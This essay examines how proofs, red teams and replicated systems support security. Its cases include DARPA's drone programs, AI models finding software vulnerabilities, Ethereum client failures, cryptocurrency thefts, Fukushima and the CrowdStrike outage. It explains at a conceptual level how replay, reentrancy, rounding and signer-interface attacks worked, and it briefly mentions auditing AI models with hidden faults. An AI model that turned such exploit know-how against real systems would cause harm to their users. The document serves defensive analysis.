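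One of the flaws was a replay attack, in which an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later. An attacker who records an operator's command to turn left, for example, can make the drone turn left again an hour later. The recorded message is well formed and carries valid authentication, so a rule against unauthenticated messages doesn't stop it. The designers also need a rule against accepting the same message twice, much as the Wi-Fi proof needed a rule against installing a key twice.

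The two accounts are compatible, because a system can contain flaws that no attacker has used to take control of the aircraft. Pike's version is probably the fairest. He writes that the red team looked for vulnerabilities in his team's systems and mostly found none. Draper's team left the details to separate assessment reports, so it is hard to judge how serious the remaining flaws were.

Some of the flaws the red team found did not count, because HACMS had ruled them out of scope. The program excluded physical access to the vehicles and assumed that the hardware was correct. It also excluded radio jamming, since nobody can stop an enemy from transmitting. These were sensible choices for a program about software, and Fisher and colleagues point out that remote attacks are the ones that can hit many vehicles at once. But an enemy can choose the excluded routes, so a clean result applies only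 to the routes the red team could try.

### The successor program

DARPA's next program, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), tried to make these methods usable by ordinary engineers. *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale* (Cofer, Amundson and colleagues, 2022) presents tools that analyze a model of a system, suggest security requirements and insert protective components. In a surveillance drone, for example, the tools added filters that pass only well-formed messages and a monitor that raises an alert if a flight plan enters a forbidden zone. They also added a check for tampering with the ground station's software. This fills part of a gap that HACMS had left, because a compromised ground station could otherwise send properly authenticated commands.

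Aerospace engineers with no experience of formal methods then used the tools on the avionics of the CH-47F, a large military transport helicopter. In a laboratory, they added a wireless network for the crew's tablets, with a gateway running on seL4 to protect the existing systems. They finished on time and within budget. However, nobody had updated seL4's proofs for the gateway's processor, so the isolation between the gateway's partitions was not fully verified.

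The drone withstood what Cofer, Amundson and colleagues call "a variety of cyber attacks", but they do not describe the attackers or say how long they had. CASE is therefore better evidence that engineers can use the tools than that the systems built with them are secure. DARPA also reports successes with satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, again without details.

### What a failed attack proves

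Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a system has a serious flaw, and a red team would find such a flaw 70 percent of the time. In a hundred such systems, 20 have a flaw. The team finds 14 of these, so 6 flawed systems pass, along with the 80 sound ones. A system that passes therefore has a 6 in 86 chance of being flawed, or about 7 percent.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If p is the chance of a flaw before the attack and d is the team's find rate, then

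P(flaw | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

If the team found only 20 percent of flaws, it would catch 4 of the 20. The other 16 flawed systems would pass along with the 80 sound ones, so the chance that a system has a flaw would fall only from 20 percent before the test to about 17 percent after it passes.

Peterson and colleagues called it strong evidence when a system passes both a proof and a red-team attack. Whether they are right depends on d, measured here as the red team's find rate for flaws that survive a proof, not for flaws in general. If most survivors are mistakes in the specification, and the red team is good at spotting those, a d of 70 percent is plausible and passing the attack adds a lot of evidence. In the invented flaw table used earlier to compare proofs and red teams, the red team would find 69 percent of the survivors. But if the survivors are mostly threats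 that nobody considered, or faults deep in the hardware, even 20 percent may be too high, and a clean red-team report then adds very little evidence.

Giving the HACMS red team access to the Linux partition was a good way to raise d, because it let them test the inner defenses directly. If they had spent their six weeks trying and failing to get in, the trial would have revealed almost nothing about those defenses. The quadcopter's outer defense was deliberately thin anyway. Its Wi-Fi link was unprotected, and Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) describes that link as the red team's way in.

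Repeating the attack with the same team helps less than it seems to. If the team had a 70 percent chance of finding any given flaw in each round, three rounds that found nothing would lower the chance of a flaw from 20 percent to 7, then 2, then 0.7 percent. But if half of the possible flaws were easy to find, with a 70 percent chance per round, and half were hard, with a 20 percent chance, the chance of a flaw would fall only to 12, then 8, then 6 percent, because each clean round mostly rules out easy flaws. A new team with different skills would probably be more useful than a third round with the same team.

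A real attacker may also have much more time than a red team. Suppose a red team has a 20 percent chance of finding a particular flaw in six weeks. If the chance stays the same for each further six weeks, an equally skilled attacker who works for a year has an 86 percent chance of finding it.

### Bug searches by AI models

Skill is the limit that has changed most since HACMS. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues reported that the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software, some of it fuzzed for years.

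One example was CGIF, a library for the GIF image format. Its code assumed that compressing data makes it smaller, which is nearly always true, and set aside memory accordingly. But the compression method keeps a table of patterns and inserts an extra marker into the output when the table is full. Claude worked out how to fill the table so that the compressed data came out larger than the original and overflowed the memory. Claude found this bug by understanding the compression method, while a fuzzer would need a very particular sequence of inputs to trigger it.

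The team looked for memory errors because the crashes they cause are easy to confirm. A no-crash proof rules out these errors, but it does not cover logic bugs, which break a program's own rules. One such rule, from Hellerstein's *No Room for Bugs* (2026), is that every voter can vote only once.

Anthropic tested AI searches for such logic bugs in December 2026, using 21 known bugs in four widely used libraries for databases, images and compression. The company's Claude Mythos 5 model received the old, unpatched source code and tried to find inputs that would trigger each bug. It used four methods:

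- Code review, in which the model works as an agent that reads the source and tests its suspicions
- Informal correctness proofs, which no proof checker verifies
- Symbolic execution, a technique that treats inputs as unknowns and solves for values that lead to a chosen point in the program
- Fuzzing, with checks written by the model

In some trials, the model also received the rule that the bug violated. The results below come from *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026). The last column applies the formula above to the find rates without the rule.

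| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule | A 20% chance of a flaw falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 | 11% |
| Informal proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 | 13% |
| Symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 13 of 21 | 20% |
| Fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 | 20% |

A clean fuzzing result was almost no evidence that these bugs were absent. Symbolic execution was hardly better, because the model found its 13 bugs by reading the source and the symbolic engine confirmed only two of them. Stating the rule greatly helped the two best methods, which fits the view that much of the difficulty now is knowing what a program should do.

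Fuzzing finds more bugs if someone supplies a way to recognize wrong answers. matklad (2026), in *Finding Bugs*, recommends writing a slow, simple version of an algorithm and comparing its answers with those of the fast one. His fuzzer for a text-matching library found a logic bug that someone else's fuzzer had missed, as well as another bug. He admits that this is weak evidence, since he knew which bug he was after. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, describe an AI agent that infers properties a program should have and then tests them. The agent found bugs in popular Python packages such as NumPy.

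Find rates in real searches would probably be lower than those in the table. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each run, and a bug counted as found if any of them produced different results in the old and patched versions. A defender looking for unknown bugs has no patched version to compare with, so the model would also have to notice that a result was wrong. The test bugs were also already known, and *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the newer models remembered some of them.

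Even so, few red teams have a measured rate of finding flaws. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains why this rate is hard to measure for people who audit AI models. One team can hide a fault in a model to test whether auditors find it. Human auditors vary in skill and can't repeat the test once they know the answer, but an AI auditor can repeat it with no memory of earlier attempts.

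In a separate round of testing, Anthropic's researchers found new bugs in important software. One, in a macOS helper program that runs with full administrator rights, let any local user take ownership of system files and then gain control of the machine. Hardware memory protection doesn't help, because the program never accesses memory improperly. Claude also found more than a hundred violations in Linux's eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before they can run inside the kernel. One had been there since 2020 and let a local user gain extra privileges. Because the verifier is a safety layer, a mistake in it can let unsafe programs run in the kernel.

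### Attackers who improve after the trial

Anthropic also gave the same 21 bugs to several generations of models, using code review without the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, Claude Opus 5.5 found thirteen and Claude Mythos 5.2 found fifteen. A clean report from Opus 4.5 would lower a 20 percent chance of a flaw to 16 percent, and one from Mythos 5.2 would lower it to 7 percent. These results are close to the two invented cases above. Some of the improvement may come from memorization, but memorization alone can't easily explain a rise from one bug to fifteen.

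A red-team result therefore becomes less informative over time, because it shows only how a system fared against the attackers of its day, and a later attacker can try again with better tools. In Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), an unreleased model found flaws and combined them into five complete attacks on browsers and operating systems. One of these attacks ran an attacker's code remotely on Linux machines without any action by a user.

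The program's human red team last tested the HACMS aircraft in 2017. The trial's age matters less for the camera partition's isolation, because the kernel's proof covers any code an attacker could write, if its assumptions hold. Much of the aircraft's remaining security depended on careful engineering and the red team's failure to break it. An owner who wanted to rely on those parts today would need to repeat the trial with current AI models.

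### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

Finding a flaw makes a system safer only if someone fixes it. Pike recalled a Google employee saying that new bug-finding tools were of no interest because the company already had more open bugs than it had time to fix. That was in 2016, and AI has since made the imbalance much worse.

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its model Claude Mythos Preview to help secure critical software (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). CyberScoop reports that the model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Human experts checked 1,752 of those the model rated high or critical and confirmed that over 90 percent were real. So most of the serious findings deserve attention, but people have to sort and report them, and design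 and distribute the patches.

Anthropic warned that Claude Mythos Preview now finds flaws faster than teams can verify, disclose and patch them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. Anthropic describes the human capacity for this work as the bottleneck.

Well-staffed organizations can fix large numbers of flaws. The Decoder reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities the model had found in Firefox 150. But even Microsoft struggled to fix the weaknesses the model had exposed. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers meeting in May as the company raced to fix them. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

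Keles (2026) filed more than 500 bug reports in a month and began to wonder whether bugs that billions of people had never run into were important (*Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*). That doubt is reasonable for bugs that people would only trigger by accident, but attackers look for rare inputs on purpose and may have the same AI models as the defender.

Until a reported flaw is patched, the other layers have to contain it. The Little Bird's partitions contained the camera software, which the designers expected to be vulnerable and left largely unchanged. Developers can also reduce the number of flaws awaiting patches by removing a whole class of them at once, as Ivory did with memory errors on the quadcopter.

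## The record of decentralized systems under attack

Public blockchains such as Bitcoin and Ethereum divide control among operators, rather than dividing authority among components as HACMS did. They have run in the open for more than a decade. Thieves who find a way to steal from their users can often keep the money, so people attack these systems without being hired to.

### Why surviving one faulty replica takes four

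The shared ledger described earlier, in which three of four companies have to agree on a payment, is the smallest arrangement that can survive one corrupt member. Suppose only three companies, A, B and C, kept the ledger. They would have to accept a payment when two of them agreed, because if all three had to agree, one company could block every payment by not answering. If C were corrupt, it could tell A that a customer had paid his last $100 to a baker, and tell B that he had paid it to a butcher. If messages between A and B were slow, each would accept the payment because it and C agreed, and the customer would spend the same $100 twice.

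With four companies and a threshold of three, any two groups of three share at least two members. At most one of those is corrupt, so at least one is honest and would have had to approve both payments, which an honest company refuses to do.

The same argument works for n replicas (copies of a system) of which up to f may misbehave in any way:

1. The group must be able to decide with n − f votes, because the f faulty replicas may stay silent.
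2. Any two groups of n − f replicas share at least 2(n − f) − n = n − 2f members.
3. To rule out contradictory decisions, the shared members must include at least one honest replica, so n − 2f must be at least f + 1.

This gives n ≥ 3f + 1. Engineers call the property Byzantine fault tolerance, after a story about treacherous generals that Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease used in 1982 to explain the problem. If replicas could crash but never send false messages, 2f + 1 of them would be enough. Both figures assume that messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, as they can on the internet.

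The guarantee holds however clever the attacker is, as long as no more than f replicas fail. It says nothing about how likely that is. If each of four replicas fails 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that two or more fail together is

1 − 0.99⁴ − 4 × 0.01 × 0.99³ ≈ 0.0006

or about 0.06 percent. Now suppose all four run the same program, and a shared bug defeats them all 0.5 percent of the time. By the common-cause formula, the group fails 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0006 of the time, or about 0.56 percent. Seven replicas, which can survive two faults, would only bring this down to 0.50 percent.

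Running different programs would help much more. If each of the four replicas runs its own program, a bug in one program causes one fault, which the group survives. If two replicas share a program, a bug in that program causes two faults and the group fails. In a larger group, no program should run on a third or more of the replicas.

### Ethereum's client programs

Ethereum is designed to follow this rule with close to a million voters. Its validators deposit ether, the network's currency, and vote on new blocks of transactions. Once validators with two-thirds of the deposits have voted for a block, it becomes final, meaning users can rely on it never being reversed. Each validator needs two programs, an execution client that processes transactions and a consensus client that handles the voting. Several teams write competing clients to a common specification, an approach called N-version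 programming, and Ethereum is probably the largest example of it.

According to *Client diversity*, a guide on ethereum.org, a bug in a client with more than a third of the network could stop blocks from becoming final. A bug in a client with more than two-thirds could make the network finalize an invalid chain. Validators who wanted to return to the correct chain could then lose their deposits, up to 32 ether each.

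Having several clients helped Ethereum withstand an attack in 2016, before it adopted its current voting system. Attackers tricked Geth, the dominant execution client, into reading from disk tens of thousands of times per block. Other clients did not share the weakness and kept the network going while Geth's developers fixed it. In 2021, by contrast, a bug in the consensus client Prysm involving invalid deposit data spread quickly because so many validators ran Prysm, according to *The Ethereum Clients & Diversity*, an unsigned guide.

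Separately written clients have also failed together. In May 2023, Ethereum stopped finalizing blocks on two consecutive days, for about 25 minutes and then for about an hour. A burst of valid votes that referred to old blocks triggered the failures. To check each vote, the Prysm client reconstructed the state of the network at the time of the old block, often repeating the same work, until the machines running it ran out of capacity. Teku, written by another team in another language, had a similar weakness. According to Prysm's *Mainnet postmortems*, participation in voting fell as low as 30.7 percent, although Prysm ran on only about a third of the network.

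Lighthouse, a third client, discarded the old votes and kept working. Prysm's developers concede that this design was better in this incident, but point out that it would have made things worse if the network had split into rival branches, because Lighthouse would not have passed on votes that others needed. Prysm and Teku were weak in the same condition, whereas Prysm and Lighthouse were weak in different ones, which is what Littlewood and Miller's argument for mixing methods depends on.

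Old votes overwhelmed Prysm again on December 4, 2025, hours after Ethereum's Fusaka upgrade. New code had once again made Prysm rebuild old states unnecessarily, and some machines attempted the same rebuild more than 700 times at once. The code had been on test networks for a month, but those networks never had enough validators out of sync to trigger the bug. Over about four and a half hours, Ethereum missed 248 of 1,344 blocks, and participation fell to 75 percent. Validators missed about 382 ether in rewards, worth more than $1 million according to BeInCrypto's *Prysm Bug Cost Ethereum Validators Over $1 Million After Fusaka Upgrade* (2025).

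*How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers* (Data Always, 2025) ranks the Prysm bug among the worst disruptions since the current voting system began, yet the network never stopped finalizing. Only about 31 percent of validators were running Prysm that October. If the same bug had taken out a client with half the network, participation would have dropped to around 50 percent, below the two-thirds needed to finalize.

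The newsletter Ethereal news put the consensus client Lighthouse's share at about 51 percent in early 2026, up from 43 percent in October 2025, although the increase may partly reflect different ways of counting. Among execution clients, it put Geth at about 41 percent and Nethermind at about 38. All three were above the one-third threshold but below two-thirds. Blockworks' *Big Geth users are diversifying their clients following Nethermind bug* reports that about 84 percent of validators were using Geth in January 2024, when a bug took validators running Nethermind offline for four hours. Ethereum has therefore become much less vulnerable to a bug in Geth, but more vulnerable to one in Lighthouse.

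These shares are estimates, because a validator does not have to reveal which client it runs. *Data Methodology*, a page on clientdiversity.org, describes two ways of inferring it. One identifies clients by the style in which they build blocks. The other counts the machines that answer on the network, so a machine with thousands of validators counts the same as one with a single validator.

A third source is Flashbots, which runs a relay that passes ready-made blocks to validators and can see which clients request them. In *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* (2025), Data Always found that validators relying only on Lighthouse handled 45 percent of the blocks for which the relay had data. Up to 69 percent of those blocks may have involved Lighthouse. The higher figure overstates the risk because some operators connect a validator to several clients and vote only when enough of them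 agree, so a bug in one client does not necessarily stop the validator or make it vote incorrectly.

Client shares also don't show what code the clients have in common. In 2026 the Ethereum Foundation's security team used AI agents to attack the network's software and found a flaw that let an attacker remotely crash a program using libp2p, a networking library that consensus clients depend on. OSV's *CVE-2026-34219* (2026) reports that the flaw was in the library's Rust version and remained after developers had fixed a related one. Lighthouse and the smaller client Grandine are both written in Rust, so a flaw in a library they share could make both fail.

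### Thefts in which the replicas agreed

Replication protects against replicas that process a transaction wrongly. In the best-known cryptocurrency thefts, the replicas processed everything correctly, but the instructions people had given them were wrong.

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that can hold and pay out money. In June 2016 an attacker took about 3.6 million ether from it, then worth roughly $60 million. In simplified form, the contract handled a withdrawal like this:

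1. It looked up how much the investor was owed.
2. It sent the money.
3. It set the amount owed to zero.

On Ethereum, sending money to another contract can run that contract's code. The attacker's code responded to each payment by requesting another withdrawal. The DAO's contract had not yet updated its records, which still showed the full amount owed, so it paid again. Thousands of computers ran this contract and correctly agreed on the result, so neither more computers nor a perfect set of diverse clients would have changed the outcome.

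A proof could have caught the flaw, but only with a specification that nobody may withdraw more than they are owed and a model in which the recipient's code can call the contract back. A competent red team should have caught it too, since programmers were already discussing this kind of flaw in public. Five days before the theft, one of the DAO's creators wrote that its money was not at risk. Swapping steps 2 and 3 would have prevented this particular attack.

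In March 2022, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole about $620 million from the bridge connecting Ethereum to Ronin, a blockchain for the video game Axie Infinity, and nobody noticed for six days. Withdrawals from the bridge needed signatures from five of nine validators. The hackers got these by breaking into Sky Mavis, the game's developer, not by exploiting faulty contract code. Sky Mavis held four of the nine keys and still had access to a fifth validator's signature through a permission granted months earlier to handle a surge in traffic and never revoked.

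An attacker nominally had to compromise five parties, but in practice compromising one was enough. A valid proof of the bridge's code would not have prevented the attack, because the contract was supposed to pay when it received five signatures. A proof could have covered the key arrangement only if someone had written down the requirement that no single company be able to produce five signatures, and anyone who wrote that down would have seen the problem without a proof. A red team with permission to attack the company's staff and computers would have had a good chance of finding the route, and so would a routine review of old permissions, which applies the principle of least authority to an organization.

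In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, then the largest theft of its kind. Several people had to sign each transfer from Bybit's wallet, and they prepared and reviewed transfers in a web interface from Safe, the wallet's supplier. The thieves had broken into a Safe developer's computer and altered the interface so that it showed the signers a routine transfer but sent their signing devices an instruction that gave the thieves control of the wallet. The devices displayed that instruction in a form people could hardly read, and the signers approved it.

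Bybit's signers were supposed to be separate layers of defense, but they all relied on the same interface. A proof about the wallet contract could not have helped, because the signatures were genuine and the contract executed the transaction as designed. A proof that the interface displays transactions faithfully would have applied to the original interface, not the altered one. A red team might have exposed the weakness if it had been allowed to test the supplier. Even without that permission, Bybit could have substituted a harmless but wrong transaction during a rehearsal to see whether anyone noticed. If one signer had decoded transactions on a separate machine with different software, the signers would not all have depended on the same interface.

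These three cases favor red-teaming over proof, which had an obvious role only in the DAO. This is partly because the cases are famous for failing in ways that the replicas could not detect, while contracts in which a proof exposed a flaw before launch get little attention. But the pattern extends beyond famous cases. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that thefts totaled about $2.2 billion in 2024 and attributed 44 percent of that to stolen private keys, which proofs about contracts do not protect.

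### Proofs, audits and bounties for smart contracts

Smart-contract projects come closer than almost anyone else to routinely combining the three methods. A large project typically hires several firms to audit its code before launch, sometimes has critical properties formally verified, and then offers a bounty to outsiders who report flaws. The contract runs on replicas controlled by many people.

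In *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026), the audit firm Least Authority describes how it combines these methods. Its auditors build a formal model of the code and use automated tools to search for cases where an expected property fails. People then trace each case back to the source code to see whether it is a real defect or an error in the model. While building the model, the auditors also learn what it leaves out, such as network code and code that converts data between formats, and they concentrate their manual review there. The bug hunts in proved software support the same approach.

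Least Authority does not claim that its audits provide high assurance. An audit lasts a few weeks, the code is often still changing, and many clients have no complete specification. The compilers that turn the source code into the running program are also mostly unverified. The firm would presumably sell more audits if it promised more, so its caution is fairly credible.

The Ethereum Foundation's team had a similar experience with its AI agents. Baxevanis (2026), in *The triage is the product*, reports that almost none of the flaws the agents suspected in mature, heavily audited code were real. More held up in less-explored code and in formally verified code, where a proof covers a model and people only assume that the deployed program matches it. He gives no numbers, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The agents also sometimes produced worthless proofs, of theorems that were true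 whatever the code did.

His agents were worst at finding flaws that can be exploited only by taking individually valid steps in an order nobody intended. In November 2025, thieves used a flaw of this kind to take more than $100 million from the token pools of Balancer, an exchange that runs as a set of smart contracts. Several respected firms had audited Balancer's code, which had held customers' money for years, and the exchange offered a large bounty for reporting flaws.

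The flaw was in how the contracts rounded numbers. To compare tokens of different values, they multiplied an amount by an exchange rate and rounded down to a whole number of tiny units. With ordinary amounts, the loss is negligible. But if a pool holds only 8 units of a token and the rate is 1.1, the contract records 8 instead of 8.8, an error of 9 percent. Within one transaction, the attackers traded a pool's balances down to a few units, then made dozens of small trades that each exploited the rounding. The accumulated errors made the pool appear worth less than it was, so the attackers could buy shares in it below their real value.

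A proof could have ruled out the attack by showing that no sequence of trades lets a trader take out more value than they put in. This is much harder to prove than a theorem about a single trade. Lim and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to move from fixed sequences of library calls to arbitrary ones. A rounding error of one unit looks harmless to auditors, and it was until someone combined it with a way to shrink the pool.

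Bounties are meant to encourage outsiders to report such flaws, but a thief may expect to earn far more by exploiting them. In 2022 Wormhole, a bridge between blockchains, paid a researcher $10 million for reporting a flaw. The bounty was among the largest ever, but only about 3 percent of what a thief had taken from Wormhole through another flaw a few weeks before the report. Bounties work best on people who would rather not commit crimes, and can't offer enough to deter a government that steals to fund itself.

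### Whether survival shows that a system is sound

Some supporters of secure decentralized systems argue that these attacks are useful. A company can run insecure software for years because attackers are busy elsewhere and someone will usually cover its losses. A flaw in a blockchain system costs its owners money at once, and they are rarely repaid. Bitcoin's entire value, for example, serves as a bounty for anyone who can break it. Weak systems therefore fail early and publicly, and those that survive should be sound.

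If this is right, it would also solve the problem of getting people to adopt secure software, which other arguments for it leave open. Peterson and colleagues consider adoption the main obstacle, and note that most of the techniques needed for secure systems, including capabilities, date from the 1960s and 1970s. They expect people to panic after a major breach and spend more on familiar methods that don't work. An environment that quickly destroys insecure systems would give builders a stronger reason to change.

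Surviving years of attack is some evidence that a system is secure. Nobody has forged a payment on Bitcoin or Ethereum by outvoting the honest participants, despite the enormous reward. Attackers have had years to try, compared with weeks for a hired red team, and they have no rules of engagement. Contracts that have held large sums for a long time are probably safer than new ones.

But a contract can also survive by luck. Suppose half of all new contracts have a serious flaw, and attackers have a 20 percent chance each year of finding any given flaw. Of 1,000 contracts, 500 would be sound, and 256 of the 500 flawed ones would survive three years. About a third of the survivors would therefore be flawed. Balancer's contracts looked sound until the theft.

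Bitcoin ran for about a year with a serious flaw that exposure to attackers did not reveal. Until September 2018, the flaw in its main program would have let a miner create new bitcoins by spending the same coins twice in one transaction. Attackers had a strong financial incentive to find it, but as far as anyone knows, none did. An outside developer found the flaw and reported it.

Survival can also depend on size rather than design. Ethereum Classic began as a copy of Ethereum, kept by people who objected to Ethereum's reversal of the DAO theft. It worked in much the same way but had far less computing power behind it. In August 2020 attackers repeatedly gained control of a majority of that power and spent the same coins twice. Ethereum's protection came mostly from the cost of obtaining more computing power than everyone else combined, which would be easy to mistake for a strength of the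 design when looking at Ethereum alone.

Updates further weaken the evidence from a long record. The Prysm code that failed in December 2025 was about a month old, however long Prysm itself had been in use. Most attackers on a blockchain want to steal, so a long record is better evidence of resistance to theft than to sabotage. Someone who could have knocked every Prysm validator offline in November 2025 would have gained very little. Power grids and aircraft face enemies whose goal is the damage itself. Their builders also can't rely on selection, because selection requires letting many systems fail to see which survive.

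### What dividing control costs

The Prysm team received its first reports at 03:30 UTC and approved a workaround 50 minutes later. After that, the developers could only ask operators to apply it, and participation did not pass 95 percent until 07:12. This was a favorable case, because operators needed to change only one setting and already had the necessary code on their machines. In their rush, the developers also described the setting wrongly, thinking it switched off a faulty feature when it switched on a new one that avoided the problem.

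Security flaws are harder to handle because developers have to persuade thousands of strangers to install a fix without telling attackers what it fixes. *Open-Source Ethereum Execution Client Hyperledger Besu Resolves Security Vulnerability* (Faridi, 2026) describes a typical case. The developers of Besu, an execution client, released a fix on July 27, 2026, and published the details on August 14, which gave operators 18 days to install it. But the code is public, so an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, and AI models now make that comparison much faster.

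On November 9, 2026, Lighthouse's developers released an urgent security update, again without details, according to EconoTimes' *Sigma Prime Flags Lighthouse Beacon-Node Security Patch as High Priority* (2026). If Lighthouse still had 51 percent of the network and the flaw let an attacker crash it, an attack could have threatened finality until about 35 percent of its users had installed the update. Reducing the vulnerable machines to 17 percent of the network would have required two-thirds of users to install it. Automatic updates would protect machines faster, but whoever controlled the updates could disable or corrupt every copy at once.

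Having several clients also means more pairings to test. Ryan (2022), in *Finalized no. 33*, counted 15 possible pairings of three execution clients with five consensus clients. By 2026 there were six of each, which made 36 pairings. Some bugs appear in only one pairing. After the Fusaka upgrade, the execution client Nethermind wrongly reported a block as invalid when it ran with the consensus client Nimbus (New Week in Ethereum, 2025). Testing each client separately might not have exposed this bug.

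Every additional client needs its own team to keep it secure, and AI has increased the work. The Teku team used to receive about 100 vulnerability reports a year, and EconoTimes' *Consensys Plans Post-Quantum and AI Defense Push for Ethereum Clients* (2026) reports that the number has climbed sharply. Sigma Prime's *update 43* says that enough of the AI-written reports about Lighthouse are real that sorting them takes a meaningful share of development time. Some of the flaws found are serious. DL News' *AI-powered audit uncovers ‘high-severity’ bug in Ethereum software* describes an unexploited bug in Nethermind that could have affected nearly 40 percent of validators, enough to stop finality. With fewer clients, more people could work on each, but each bug would be more dangerous.

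No one can order Ethereum's operators to run a less popular client, and each of them gains little by switching alone. A week after the Nethermind failure of 2024, 6 percent of node operators had changed their execution client. In the two weeks after the Prysm failure, Data Always saw no meaningful rise in the use of Lighthouse. This was fortunate, because Lighthouse was already too large and Prysm's users might have moved to it.

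Lido, a service that stakes ether for its customers through many separate operators, has had more success in diversifying client software by coordinating its operators. At the end of 2025, the most common consensus client had only a 27.5 percent share among its main group of operators. But Lido's validators held about 23 percent of all staked ether, so a lot of influence is concentrated in the organization that does the most to diversify clients.

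The same uncertainty about who is in charge affected the response to the DAO theft. No company had the authority to return the money, and the contract had no procedure for doing so. After a month of argument, most of Ethereum's users adopted a version of the software that moved the stolen ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. The rescue worked because the DAO's rules locked the attacker's share for several weeks, whereas the thieves at Ronin and Bybit could move the money immediately.

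## Accidents in which layers failed together or caused the harm

Official accident reports are more detailed than most accounts of hacks, because investigators can inspect the equipment and question the staff. They show that one event can disable several layers, that a layer can itself cause harm, and that people can become less careful because they trust the other layers.

### The flood at Fukushima Daiichi

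On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the coast of Japan. Three of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant were running, and all three shut down automatically. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, however, and most of the equipment for removing that heat needed electricity. According to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the plant lost its defenses in this order:

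| Layer | What defeated it | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| Power from the grid | The earthquake damaged lines and switching equipment | Nothing |
| Seawalls built for a 5.5-meter tsunami | A wave that reached 14 to 15 meters | The walls had stopped a smaller wave ten minutes earlier |
| Seawater pumps on the shore, which cooled ten of the 13 diesel generators | The same wave | Three generators cooled by air |
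| The diesel generators and their switchgear | Water in the buildings | One air-cooled generator, at Unit 6 |
| Batteries | Water in Units 1, 2 and 4, within about 15 minutes | Batteries in Units 3, 5 and 6 |

After the earthquake, the diesel generators had started automatically and restored power to all six units. But most of the equipment was low enough for one wave to reach it, so in the beta-factor model β was close to 100 percent for a flood of that depth. If each generator had instead failed independently once in a hundred demands, the chance of losing all but one would have been less than 1 in 10²⁰.

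The air-cooled generators gave the plant some diversity because they didn't need the seawater pumps. The flood seems not to have damaged those at Units 2 and 4, but they couldn't supply power because their switchgear was in a basement that filled with water.

The surviving generator kept Unit 6 safe and supplied Unit 5 through a cable that the operator, TEPCO, had installed about a decade earlier. TEPCO had linked the reactors only in pairs, so Units 1 to 4 could not use it. At Unit 3 the batteries kept cooling running for about a day and a half, but the fuel still melted, as it did in Units 1 and 2.

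Unit 1 also had a cooling system that could run without pumps, because steam condensed in a tank and flowed back as water. Operators had switched it off just before the wave arrived, following a procedure to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly. When they tried to restart it that evening, it didn't work, apparently because another set of valves had closed. Those valves are designed to close when their control power fails, which is sensible if a pipe has burst because it traps the radioactive steam. Here it cut off the reactor's cooling.

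The later levels of defense failed too. The operators of Units 1 and 2 could no longer read the pressure or water level in their reactors, and had no procedure for losing both the generators and the batteries. Fire engines could inject water only at pressures below 8 bar, and the pressure in Unit 1 was still near 70 bar. The IAEA concludes that the flood caused common-cause failures at each of the first three levels of defense in depth, and left the plant in a condition that the fourth level was not designed to handle.

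A red team might have thought of flooding the basement, but TEPCO's own trial calculation, run before the accident with a newer model of offshore earthquakes, had already predicted a flood similar to the one that came. TEPCO was still evaluating the result in 2011 and had taken no extra precautions.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches for signs of an attack on a customer's computers. On July 19, 2024, one of its updates crashed millions of them. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how it happened:

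1. In February, CrowdStrike introduced a new type of detection rule. The definition of the rule listed 21 inputs, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20.
2. The first rules of this type had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last position. The software therefore never looked for the missing input. The tests also used a wildcard there.
3. On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a specific match in the last position. An automatic validator approved it, because the validator also expected 21 inputs.
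4. The software tried to read the twenty-first item in a list of 20. It read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

An error like this in an ordinary program would usually have stopped only that program. CrowdStrike's software runs partly inside the Windows kernel, where it can monitor and block more, so its failure crashed the whole computer. It also loads early when a computer starts, to catch malware that does the same. Many computers therefore crashed again each time they restarted, and someone had to repair them by hand.

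Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 percent of the total, but many belonged to organizations that run critical services. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* reports disruptions to nearly 1,100 services at 759 US hospitals, although most of these services had no clinical role or were impossible to classify. Geller, a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive, puts the damage in the billions of dollars.

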